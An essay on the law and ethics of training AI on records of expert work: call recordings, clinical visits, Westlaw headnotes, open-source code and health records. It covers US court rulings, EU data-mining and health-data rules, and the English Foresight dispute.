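- A federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over calls to a dentist's office in January 2026. He or she applied the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business. Cahoy (2026), in *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, notes that the judge called refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to the service.
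- In June 2026 a federal judge ruled for Papa John's under a different section of the California law, which covers calls between landline, cordless and cellular phones. The pizza chain's call centre used none of these, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call recording law to traditional phones*.
- In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's use of its Gemini AI in Gmail and other services, because the users hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed or shown how it had harmed them. They have since amended their complaint, according to Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*.

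A person ordering a pizza can't know what kind of phone the call centre uses or whether the AI vendor is legally a telephone company. These facts also have little to do with why she might object. The National Law Review reports that one federal judge, in a case about website tracking, urged California's legislature to replace the statute.

The statute also has a gap for archived calls. In the 1985 case, the California Supreme Court distinguished letting someone listen during a call from repeating its contents afterwards. A vendor that transcribes a call as it happens looks like a second listener. But in the login example, the software company recorded the call itself and later gave the transcript to an AI firm, which looks more like repetition. Other sections require consent to the recording, but the company can meet that requirement by announcing that the call is being recorded. So a caller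 may have a stronger claim against a vendor that transcribed one minute of a call live than against a developer that buys ten years of recorded calls.

### When the patient and the clinician disagree

Suppose the patient with headaches is happy for a developer to use her visit because she hopes the research will help her daughter, who has them too. Her doctor refuses. He doesn't want a company to imitate how he questions patients, and he worries that somebody will search the recordings for his mistakes. In California he can generally prevent the recording, because both he and the patient must agree to it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. But his employer could make the scribe a condition of his job, and his consent would then be as weak as any employee's. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look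 at the black box*, wants health care to settle who controls the recordings before that happens.

The doctor has less power once the recording exists. HIPAA protects the patient's information but not his style of questioning. The patient can request a copy of her signed note and give it to any developer, and I think she should be able to, since it is mostly about her. The audio is different because half of it is his work. Her permission releases him from his duty to keep her secrets, but it doesn't override his own objection to being imitated. A developer could respect both of them by leaving out his side of the conversation and using the facts of her case to train a model that recognises causes of headaches. This wouldn't work for a model that conducts consultations, because such a model would need to learn from his questions.

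Now suppose the doctor likes the scribe and wants it to improve, but the patient refuses. This case is easier because he owes her confidentiality, so neither he nor the hospital can waive it for her. Her refusal also causes little trouble if she gives it in time, because the doctor can switch the software off and type the note. But she may be in pain, or afraid of annoying the doctor who is about to treat her, so her answer doesn't mean much unless he makes refusing easy. He should also ask about training separately from the note, because many patients might welcome a doctor who looks at them instead of a keyboard and still not want the vendor to keep the conversation.

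A patient's refusal protects her much less if she gives it after the vendor has trained a model on the recording of her visit, and HIPAA doesn't require anyone to look for her records in de-identified data.

Either person can reasonably refuse, so a shared recording seems to need everyone's permission, as the consultant's spreadsheet did. But the people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

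### What professional confidentiality adds

A support agent usually has to keep customers' information private because her employer's policy or the law on personal data requires it. A doctor, lawyer or therapist also has a professional duty of confidentiality that covers what they learn through their work and continues after the patient or client leaves.

Because of this duty, the patient's argument also concerns the public. People tell doctors about their drinking, and lawyers about their crimes, because they expect them to keep quiet. If patients hear that hospitals sell transcripts, some may withhold things their doctors need to know, even if nobody has sold their own transcripts. The risk is perhaps greatest in mental health care, where providers increasingly record sessions with AI. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports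 that both patients and practitioners are worried. HIPAA gives extra protection to notes that a therapist keeps separate from the main medical record, but a scribe's note that goes straight into that record wouldn't qualify.

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality already produces something close to the rule that the patient wants. In a formal opinion of July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about their case into an AI tool that learns from what its users enter. It added that boilerplate in an engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the risk. One vague question at the start of a meeting is unlikely to give the client that understanding.

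But confidentiality doesn't always prevent new uses. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a company that wanted to buy prescription data from pharmacists with patients' names removed. The government's health department had advised that this would breach patients' confidence. The court disagreed, because patients' privacy wasn't at risk and they didn't own the information. The ruling gives little help to a patient who objects to the purpose itself rather than to the risk of being identified.

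### The cost of asking again

Hospitals and vendors object that they can't keep going back to people for permission. A patient who visited six years ago may have moved or died, and a call centre may have no way to reach someone who phoned once about a password. People who do receive a form may sign it without reading it. Record-holders also have a point about fairness, because a patient who uses an AI scribe but refuses to contribute is benefiting from a tool that developers built with other people's records. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) observes that AI products need data to improve, and that the easiest data to get is the data they already process.

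If a hospital with 500,000 visits a year spent an extra minute at each one asking for consent to new recordings, it would need about 8,300 more hours of staff time, or roughly four full-time jobs. It could ask less often by letting patients make a standing choice and change it later. A lawsuit could cost far more than asking for consent. Saucedo's suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax, so 10,000 unlawful recordings could in theory cost $50 million.

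The need for improvement is also a weaker argument than it looks, because a vendor needs many conversations but not everyone's. If it handled ten million visits a year and only one patient in twenty agreed to training, it would still have 500,000 recordings, though it would have to check whether those patients were typical. It could also pay people to act out consultations. Improving a service can also mean very different things. Fixing the scribe's spelling of a drug name helps the next patient at the same clinic, and few patients would object. But a patient who agreed to that hasn't agreed to help build a product that replaces the doctor.

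Old archives are harder because asking everyone may be impossible. A record-holder could announce the new use and let people opt out, which is easier than asking each person first. But an opt-out only works for people who know about it and can use it. A lawsuit against Granola, an app that transcribes meetings from the user's own computer, alleges that on some plans it trains on anonymised meetings unless the customer opts out. According to Bleicher and Landis, the complaint alleges that the other people in the meeting, who may not know that Granola is running, can't opt out unless they have their own accounts.

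## The developer's claim to learn from lawfully held records and code

An AI developer that buys a company's archive has the copyright owner's permission, even if staff or callers object to the sale. But developers also train on much expert work that nobody sold them, such as published manuals, help pages and public code on GitHub. They claim that anyone who lawfully holds a copy of such work may train a model on it without asking the owner.

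Suppose a senior agent at the accounting-software company writes a guide to login faults, and the company puts it on its public help pages. A model trained on thousands of such guides learns to ask for the error message before suggesting a new password. Developers say this is a pattern, and nobody owns patterns. A new recruit at a rival company could read the same guide, pick up the same habit and use it for the rest of her career without paying anyone. They add that a duty to ask permission would protect established companies. A start-up can't negotiate with the owners of a million web pages, so only firms that own large archives or can afford to buy them could build models, and the public would lose useful tools.

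The comparison with a reader is weaker than it looks because a developer has to copy the guide onto its own computers, and copyright restricts copying. The recruit learns without copying it. Developers would have a stronger argument if they claimed a right to analyse what they hold. A linguist may scan a novel to count how often the author uses "and", and training is arguably a very elaborate kind of counting. But the linguist's count doesn't stop anyone buying the novel, whereas people may stop reading the guide once a model can answer their questions.

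In the US, developers make this argument through fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Fair use applies only to copyright claims, so a developer that wins on it may still have broken a confidentiality agreement or a privacy law. The defence therefore helps much more with a public help page than with a recorded visit to a doctor.

### Four factors and one help page

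Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and how far it is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
2. The nature of the work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, and unpublished works more than published ones.
3. How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was.
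4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Suppose two developers copy the login guide. One trains a general model that writes emails, code and recipes. The other trains a help-desk tool for the same accounting software and sells it to customers who would otherwise pay for the company's own support. Both copy the whole guide for commercial reasons, and both benefit from the guide being factual and published. But the general model has a very different purpose from the guide, and hardly anyone will use it instead of that one page. The help-desk tool has the same purpose as the guide and competes with the company that published it, so its developer has a much weaker defence.

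Two models may have learned exactly the same pattern from the same guide. Developers can still say that the pattern is free for anyone to use, but whether they may copy the guide to teach a model that pattern seems to depend largely on what they build.

### The headnotes in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training heard a case much like that of the help-desk tool. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that adds headnotes to court opinions. A headnote is a short summary of one point of law, linked to the passage it summarises. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes as part of their jobs. Under their guidelines, a headnote should follow the court's language and make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion. The headnotes are probably closer to a record of expert work than any other works in the main AI copyright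 cases.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross trained it. A contractor, LegalEase, produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that its writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross's own expert found that the memo questions closely resembled 2,830 headnotes, and the trial judge ruled that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of those headnotes had been copied.

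Ross therefore got both the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage answers which question. The judgement was probably more useful for training a search engine, but the court ruled on the wording. If the memo writers had put every question in their own words and kept the editors' links, Ross would have had nearly the same training data, and Thomson Reuters would have had a harder case.

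On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled for Thomson Reuters, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright because the editors had chosen what to include and how to express it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect an expression when the idea can be expressed in very few ways. The objection has some force, since an accurate summary of a legal rule must stay close to the rule.

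Ross had called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Ross's users saw only passages from public opinions, never the headnotes. The judges thought this made little difference, because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find the law. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) reports that they treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

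*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court weighed the other factors. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped Ross slightly. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's headnotes, but the judges regarded each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed it. Ross already had about ten million free opinions it could use to write its own questions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The court found for Thomson Reuters on market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

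The trial judge had found the case difficult. His *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) revised his own 2023 ruling, which had left fair use for a jury to decide. Even then he thought the amount copied favoured Ross, according to Klehr Harrison's *In a First-of-Its-Kind Ruling*, but the appeals court was stricter.

The ruling's reach is uncertain because Ross's system was not generative AI. The appeals court explicitly noted that the system wrote nothing of its own. The developer of a generative model can argue that the model creates new text and so transforms its sources more than a search engine does. But a model that writes its own legal summaries could compete with the headnotes more directly than Ross did. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the side of copyright owners, whom Madigan's employer, the Copyright Alliance,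 represents. Copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in the pending generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Whether asking permission protects incumbents

Ross's history supports some of what developers say about established companies. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content*. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross closed its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Newer legal research companies filed a brief supporting Ross under the name Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). At the oral argument, Ross's lawyer said the trial ruling brought into question "the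 core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026).

But Ross could have built its search engine without the headnotes. If writing each question from an opinion had taken an extra ten minutes, 25,000 questions would have taken about 4,200 more hours, or roughly two people working for a year. That is a real expense for a start-up, but many could afford it. Needing permission is a much greater obstacle when the record has no free substitute. For example, a developer could not learn from public documents how an airline's own booking system fails.

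Ross was also a poor example of a developer that held its material lawfully. Brinsa recounts that Ross tried to access Westlaw with the credentials of an investor's law firm after learning that doing so broke Westlaw's terms, and that one employee used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The court said this conduct counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

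### The California rulings

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI in cases about books. In one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. A developer in his court therefore has good reason to check where its copies came from.

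Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had trained its Llama models on books. He stressed that the authors who sued had lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of market harm. He warned that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges disagreed about what counts as market harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought this comparison badly wrong, because no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He worried that AI could "flood the market" with works that compete with the originals without copying them, a harm lawyers call market dilution.

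On Chhabria's view, the accounting-software company might have a case if a model's answers made its login guide worthless, even if they repeated none of it. A developer can reply that this is ordinary competition. Copyright has never protected a writer from somebody who explains the same method better, and it would be odd to say that a method is free and then penalise a developer because people use it. The owner's best answer is that the developer copied the guide, while a rival who tested the software and wrote a new one would not have copied anything. The developer could have paid a support specialist to do the same.

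Chhabria was also unpersuaded by the warning that a duty to pay would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the works are as necessary as developers say, developers will find a way to pay for them. This is plausible for Meta, but less so for a start-up whose main competitor owns the records and refuses to license them.

Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but both California judges refused to count it for transformative training. Counting these fees is circular, because an owner is entitled to them only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. In 1994 another federal appeals court partly avoided this problem in a case against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. It counted only licensing markets that were traditional,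 reasonable or likely to develop, and publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licences.

The dispute over training fees matters more for records of work than for novels. People buy novels to read, but nobody would buy a support agent's old chats for that, so AI developers may be the only customers for them. Unless courts count training fees, the owner of the chats can show very little market harm. If courts do count them, every archive that a company like SimpleClosure sells becomes evidence that a market exists, and developers who don't pay will find fair use harder to prove.

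### What open-source licences ask for

Open-source programmers publish their code for anyone to use, subject to the conditions in a licence. Permissive licences mainly require attribution. Under the MIT licence, for example, anyone who passes on a copy of the code, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the licence text. Programmers who want others to share code in return can choose a share-alike licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a program based on GPL code must release that program under the same terms and make its source code available.

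Training alone probably doesn't trigger either condition. If training is fair use, the developer doesn't need a licence, so it can't infringe copyright by ignoring the licence's terms. Even if training isn't fair use, the conditions mostly apply to distribution. Version 3 of the GPL lets people copy and run code privately without sharing anything. A developer that trains on GPL code and sells only online access to the model can argue that it has never distributed the code.

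Licence conditions become relevant when the model outputs a copy of licensed code. Suppose a coding assistant suggests forty lines that match a GPL function, and a programmer puts them into a product her company sells. The company may then have to meet the terms of a licence it has never seen. It would have no such obligation if the assistant had only learned from the function to check that a file exists before opening it, because copyright does not protect methods.

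Many open-source programmers would find this legal answer unsatisfying. They shared their code on the understanding that others would credit them or share in return, and a developer can now sell a product that draws on it without doing either. But they wrote those terms to govern copies of programs, not what people or machines learn from them. A new licence could forbid training, but it would not meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on the purpose of use. Fair use might also make the ban unenforceable under copyright law.

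### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant that the companies had trained on public repositories. The programmers alleged that the companies had broken open-source licences and violated section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright notices. They did not bring an ordinary claim of copyright infringement, so the case has not tested fair use.

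Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims in 2024 because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. He let a claim for breach of the licences continue. In late 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed to consider whether the copies have to be identical, and Tigar paused the rest of the case during the appeal.

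The programmers have a good point, because the statute doesn't contain the word "identical". If changing a single variable name is enough to avoid liability, a coding assistant could strip the credit from almost anything it reproduces. The companies can answer that a looser test would threaten people who only learned from the code. A programmer who studies a function and later writes a similar one has not removed anybody's notice, and it is hard to say how similar her version would have to be to count as removing it.

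### Opt-outs for public code and Copilot sessions

Some developers have tried to respect programmers' wishes without waiting for the courts. In 2022, BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released a dataset of public code called The Stack. It originally included only code under permissive licences. Programmers can check whether the dataset contains their GitHub repositories and ask BigCode to leave them out of later versions. People who download the dataset agree to switch to the newest version, so that removals take effect. BigCode also offered a search tool with its StarCoder model, so that users could check whether the model's output matched its training data and find out whom to credit.

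Letting programmers remove their code from a dataset is much more than most developers have offered, but programmers have to hear about the dataset first and then do the work of removing their code. Removal doesn't change a model already trained on the code. Code that a programmer wrote for an employer's public repository will normally be listed under the employer's account, so she may not be able to choose to remove it.

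In March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from Copilot sessions unless users opted out. The data includes what users type, what Copilot suggests and the surrounding code. It shows which suggestions a programmer accepted and how she changed them, so it records how she works as well as the code she produces. The policy applies to free and individual paid plans and exempts business plans. GitHub has promised not to train on stored private repositories, but that promise doesn't cover the parts of a repository that Copilot reads during a session, so those parts can become training data.

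A business plan therefore protects all of a company's programmers by default, while a freelancer with an individual plan has to opt out herself. If she forgets, GitHub may train on a small client's unpublished code, and the client may not know it could have refused.

### The European exception for data mining

European law gives developers a clearer permission but lets owners withdraw it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for this purpose, including for profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the public internet, the owner should make this reservation machine-readable. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions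 that mine works for scientific research, and gives owners no opt-out.

Suppose the accounting-software company is French. If it has not reserved its rights, a commercial developer may copy its login guide, even to build a competing help-desk tool, so the developer may be better off than under American law after Ross. If the company has put a valid reservation on its website, the developer needs a licence, even to train a general model that nobody would use in place of the guide. American judges consider what the developer builds and whom it harms, while under Article 4 the owner's choice is decisive. The European rule is more predictable, and a start-up can at least use software to check a million web pages for reservations. The EU's AI Act supports this rule by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

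In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the research exception protected LAION, a German non-profit that had copied a photographer's picture while preparing an AI training dataset. The exception applied even though LAION had published the dataset for free and companies could also use it. Photographers might reasonably complain that opting out means little if researchers can collect pictures that companies then train on, though a company that makes its own copies still needs a legal basis for them. Courts may also read the exceptions narrowly. In 2025 a Munich court held that they didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

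### When the owner is not the expert

The editors who wrote the headnotes may gain nothing from Thomson Reuters's victory. What they write for Westlaw is normally work made for hire, so they can't license it or refuse to. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train an AI search feature called WestSearch Plus. The editors' work was therefore used to train AI regardless of who won, and the lawsuit decided only whether Ross could use it too.

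Europe's opt-out has the same limitation. Under EU law, an employer normally holds the economic rights in programs that its staff write as part of their jobs, so the employer decides whether to opt out. A programmer who objects to a model learning from her code can't opt out on her own, nor can she stop her employer from opting out if she wants to share it. Freelancers who keep their copyright and people who write open-source code in their spare time are in a better position because they own their work.

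Employees could still gain indirectly if owners win, because a union can ask for part of the fee a company charges for its records. If training is fair use, a developer that lawfully holds a copy doesn't have to pay the company, and the union has no fee to bargain over. But editors at Westlaw might have preferred Ross to survive, since a second legal research company could have hired them.

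## The public's claim to use records for shared benefit

Developers can learn from a login guide because it was published. Medical records aren't, but researchers could use them to help people other than the patient. Suppose a common headache drug causes a stroke in one of every 50,000 people who take it. No single doctor would treat enough patients to notice, but a researcher with a whole country's records might. Some ethicists and health officials argue that society may therefore use such records without asking each patient first. They argue mainly on behalf of future patients, who can't bargain with a hospital or sue it.

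### The duty to contribute

A doctor knows which drug to try because earlier patients took it and somebody recorded what happened. The bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that patients who benefit from this knowledge are obliged to help add to it. It is unfair for a patient to accept treatment based on other patients' records while withholding her own.

In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) appeal instead to the duty of easy rescue, the duty to help someone in serious need when doing so requires little sacrifice. If you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should wade in, even though you will ruin your shoes. If sharing a record would burden a patient no more than losing a pair of shoes, and could prevent a stroke, it seems she should share it.

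Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that no version of this duty is a perfect duty to take part in research. A perfect duty, like the duty not to steal, binds you on every occasion, while an imperfect duty, like the duty to give to charity, lets you choose when and how to fulfil it. A patient who donates blood every few months may already have done her share. Her duty to be generous doesn't entitle a hospital to take her record, just as it doesn't entitle a charity to take money from her bank account. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* summarises the philosopher Müller's further argument that a rescuer has a direct obligation to the person in front of her, whereas a patient who shares data has nobody in front of her.

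Müller's point seems weaker than Ploug's, because a stroke is just as bad for a stranger. Defenders of the public's claim can answer Ploug by comparing the contribution to a tax. We don't let people choose whether to pay for hospitals, and few of us call that theft. But legislators set taxes, publish what they spend them on and can lose the next election.

A veto also does some harm, though how much depends on its form. Patients in England can opt out of having their records used for research and planning, and 5.69 percent had done so as of July 2026 (House of Lords Library, 2026). In a dataset of 57 million people, a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about 570 times. Opt-outs at that rate would remove about 32 of those patients. If researchers had to ask everyone first and only one in ten agreed, about 57 patients would remain. Requiring researchers to ask first would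 therefore hurt future patients much more than letting people opt out, at least if the people who opt out resemble those who stay. So the argument is a good one for using records by default, but a much weaker one for refusing people an opt-out.

### The conditions

Those who defend the public's claim usually attach conditions that follow from their argument. A duty to help others can justify only uses that help others, so the purpose must be public. Researchers tend to think well of their own projects, so someone independent should approve them. Patients can't object to a use they have never heard of, so the record-holder should publish the uses it allows. The duty also applies only while the burden on patients stays small, so access must be secure.

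A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. Staff check each result before releasing it. Records can be misused when researchers can take copies. UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. According to the House of Lords Library, data that approved researchers had downloaded from it appeared for sale online in April 2026.

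OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying English GP records, is stricter. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and the researchers see only summary results. The code is public. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has approved 200 Covid-19 projects on the platform, and these have led to more than 90 papers (*The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, NHS England, 2025).

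These checks work less well for AI. Staff can see when a row in a table describes only two patients, but they can't read through a model's billions of parameters to see whether it has memorised someone's history. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for medical privacy, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers should test such models inside the environment and take out only what they learn. That would protect patients, but a hospital couldn't run the model on its own computers.

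### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has written most of these conditions into law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, which covers both patients' access to their own records and secondary use. Suppose a company wants to train a model that recognises the causes of headaches. It will have to go through these steps:

1. The company applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. Universities, public agencies and individuals can apply too.
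2. The access body checks the purpose. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the permitted purposes, as part of scientific research. The research must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Nobody may use the data for advertising, or to decide whom to hire or what to charge someone for insurance.
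3. The access body normally has three months to grant or refuse a data permit, which can last up to ten years.
4. Hospitals and other record-holders must then supply the data. They can ask for protection of trade secrets, but they have no general right to refuse.
5. The company trains its model in a secure processing environment. It gets anonymised data unless it shows that it needs pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each patient's name. It must not try to identify anyone, and it can download only non-personal data.
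6. It must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that an access body has already granted, and member states may let public bodies override it for some important purposes. Doctors have no equivalent right to stop a model from learning from their notes, although the notes record their judgement as well as their patients' symptoms.

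The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of the rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. Genetic data and a few other categories follow in March 2031. Until the rules apply, there will be no evidence of how strict the access bodies will be or how many people will opt out.

### The dispute over Foresight

England has had a serious dispute over whether a model met conditions like these. The model, Foresight, predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data contained more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. Many of these events are doctors' decisions, so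 the model partly learns what a doctor would do.

The GP records among them came from a collection that the NHS had set up during the pandemic for Covid-19 purposes only. A research consortium led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) could use them under an agreement with the NHS. When the researchers publicised Foresight in May 2025, doctors' representatives said they hadn't known about it. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

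NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It maintained that the doctors' own advisory group had reviewed the agreement (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Baroness Merron (2025), a health minister, said in a written answer that independent advisers had reviewed the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022, and that the doctors' group had given advice in 2020 and 2021. After that, the consortium's own board approved individual projects, which also needed the agreement of an NHS representative.

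But according to medConfidential's complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), Foresight began only in 2023, and neither advisory group's minutes mention the model. Both accounts may well be true, since the advisers saw the agreement but apparently nobody showed them a plan to train generative AI under it.

It is also hard to say whether Foresight had a Covid purpose. Predicting who will need hospital care after an infection surely counts. But the model learned from more than 40,000 types of event, and publicity quoted by medConfidential described it as able to predict heart attacks. A limit on purpose is easy to apply to a study of one question but much harder to apply to a model that can answer thousands, because the Covid question and the others need the same training.

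The doctors objected partly because each GP practice is legally responsible for its patients' records. In a statement from RCGP (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, spoke of GPs "as data controllers" and argued that patients need to trust that nobody will use their data beyond what they gave permission for. She didn't complain that the model would imitate GPs, and she didn't ask for a share of any profit. The doctors also weren't demanding that researchers ask every patient for permission, since both organisations strongly support OpenSAFELY, which doesn't do that either.

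Guardians can have their own interests, though. A practice that controls the record also has influence over the health service, and a patient who wanted Foresight to use her data had no way to overrule the committee. The alternative is to give control to someone else. *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, by Ali (2026), a trainee GP, describes a proposal to shift control of records from clinicians to politicians and asks whether patients' trust would still be warranted.

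According to NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025), it had already told the consortium to start no new projects under the agreement, and it sent the pending ones to its independent advisers. The regulator doesn't seem to have published its findings on Foresight. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says that the regulator held NHS England, not HDR UK, responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted it. medConfidential is a party to the dispute and fiercely critical of HDR UK, so its summary calls for some caution.

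The same article quotes a paper the researchers released in August 2026. Before the pause, they had trained several versions of the model and begun to evaluate them, but hadn't asked to take any results out of the secure environment. Foresight was still paused, so the records of 57 million people had gone into a model that had not yet helped any of them. Independent advice in 2023 might have prevented this, whether it supported or opposed the project.

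In February 2026 the government opened the same GP data to research beyond Covid, but only for studies whose participants have explicitly consented, as Pulse's *GP patient data to be made available for research* explains. UK Biobank volunteers can give that consent. Foresight can't use this route because nobody asked the 57 million patients in its data for their consent.

### When a company sells the product back

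Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power for Foresight but had no access to the data or the model. A company that applies for a European permit will usually want to sell what it makes, often to the health service that supplied the records.

Profit alone doesn't defeat the public purpose. Drug companies sell medicines to hospitals that helped to test them, and patients still benefit. But the price determines how much of the benefit the public receives. If a tool saves a health service £10 million a year and costs £9 million, the public gains £1 million from records it gave away. If the tool costs £11 million, the service loses money, and the tool is worth buying only if it also makes patients healthier. The company, which invested in the records, and the public, which supplied them, can each fairly say that the other's contribution would have been worth little alone.

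Governments and hospitals have tried several ways of sharing the gains:

- **Fees and free medicines.** Under a 1998 law, Iceland gave the company deCODE an exclusive twelve-year licence to build a database of the nation's health records, in return for a yearly fee and a share of profits. Its partner Roche promised Icelanders free medicines from their joint genetic research. About 20,000 people, some 7 percent of the population, opted out. In 2003 the Supreme Court found the law's privacy protection inadequate, and deCODE never built the database.
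- **Free use.** In 2016 Moorfields Eye Hospital in London agreed to let Google's DeepMind train a system on its eye scans. If the system passed clinical trials, Moorfields could use it free for five years. Other hospitals got no such promise, and a hospital may find a tool hard to give up by the time the bill arrives.
- **Shares and royalties.** Several NHS trusts accepted shares in Sensyne Health, along with a right to royalties, for access to de-identified records. Sensyne nearly ran out of money in 2022, and the shares lost almost all their value.

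Under the more modest European rules, companies will pay fees tied to the cost of providing the data, and neither hospitals nor patients will get a share of the profits. But one company's permit doesn't stop a competitor from getting one for the same records. That may protect the public better than a share of the profits would, because competition can lower the price without anyone having to guess in advance which company will succeed. This approach works poorly if only one or two companies can afford to train the model.

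Even good terms may not persuade patients. In 2024 research by NHS England, summarised by the House of Lords Library, people trusted the NHS most with their data, and drug and technology companies least. A health service that relies on public support for research can't assume that this support extends to a company's product.

### Court files, lessons and safety reports

Much of the argument also applies outside medicine. Lawyers, teachers and engineers learn from past cases too, and the public pays for many of the records. But a duty of easy rescue applies only when the need is serious and helping requires little sacrifice. A forgotten password isn't a serious need, so the software company can't use this argument for its login calls. The sacrifice may not be small either for an expert whose income depends on the skill in the records. For example, a doctor might lose income if a model learns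 to recognise her patient's headaches, even though the patient loses nothing.

Court judgments fit the argument fairly well. When a tenant wins a case, the decision can help other tenants, and nobody asks her permission. Case files fit less well, because a divorce file may contain bank statements and accusations that a court forced someone to disclose. Governments also control the reuse of published judgments. In England, anyone who wants to run computational analysis across the National Archives' collection must apply for a free licence. France has gone further to protect the experts by making it a crime, since 2019, to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions.

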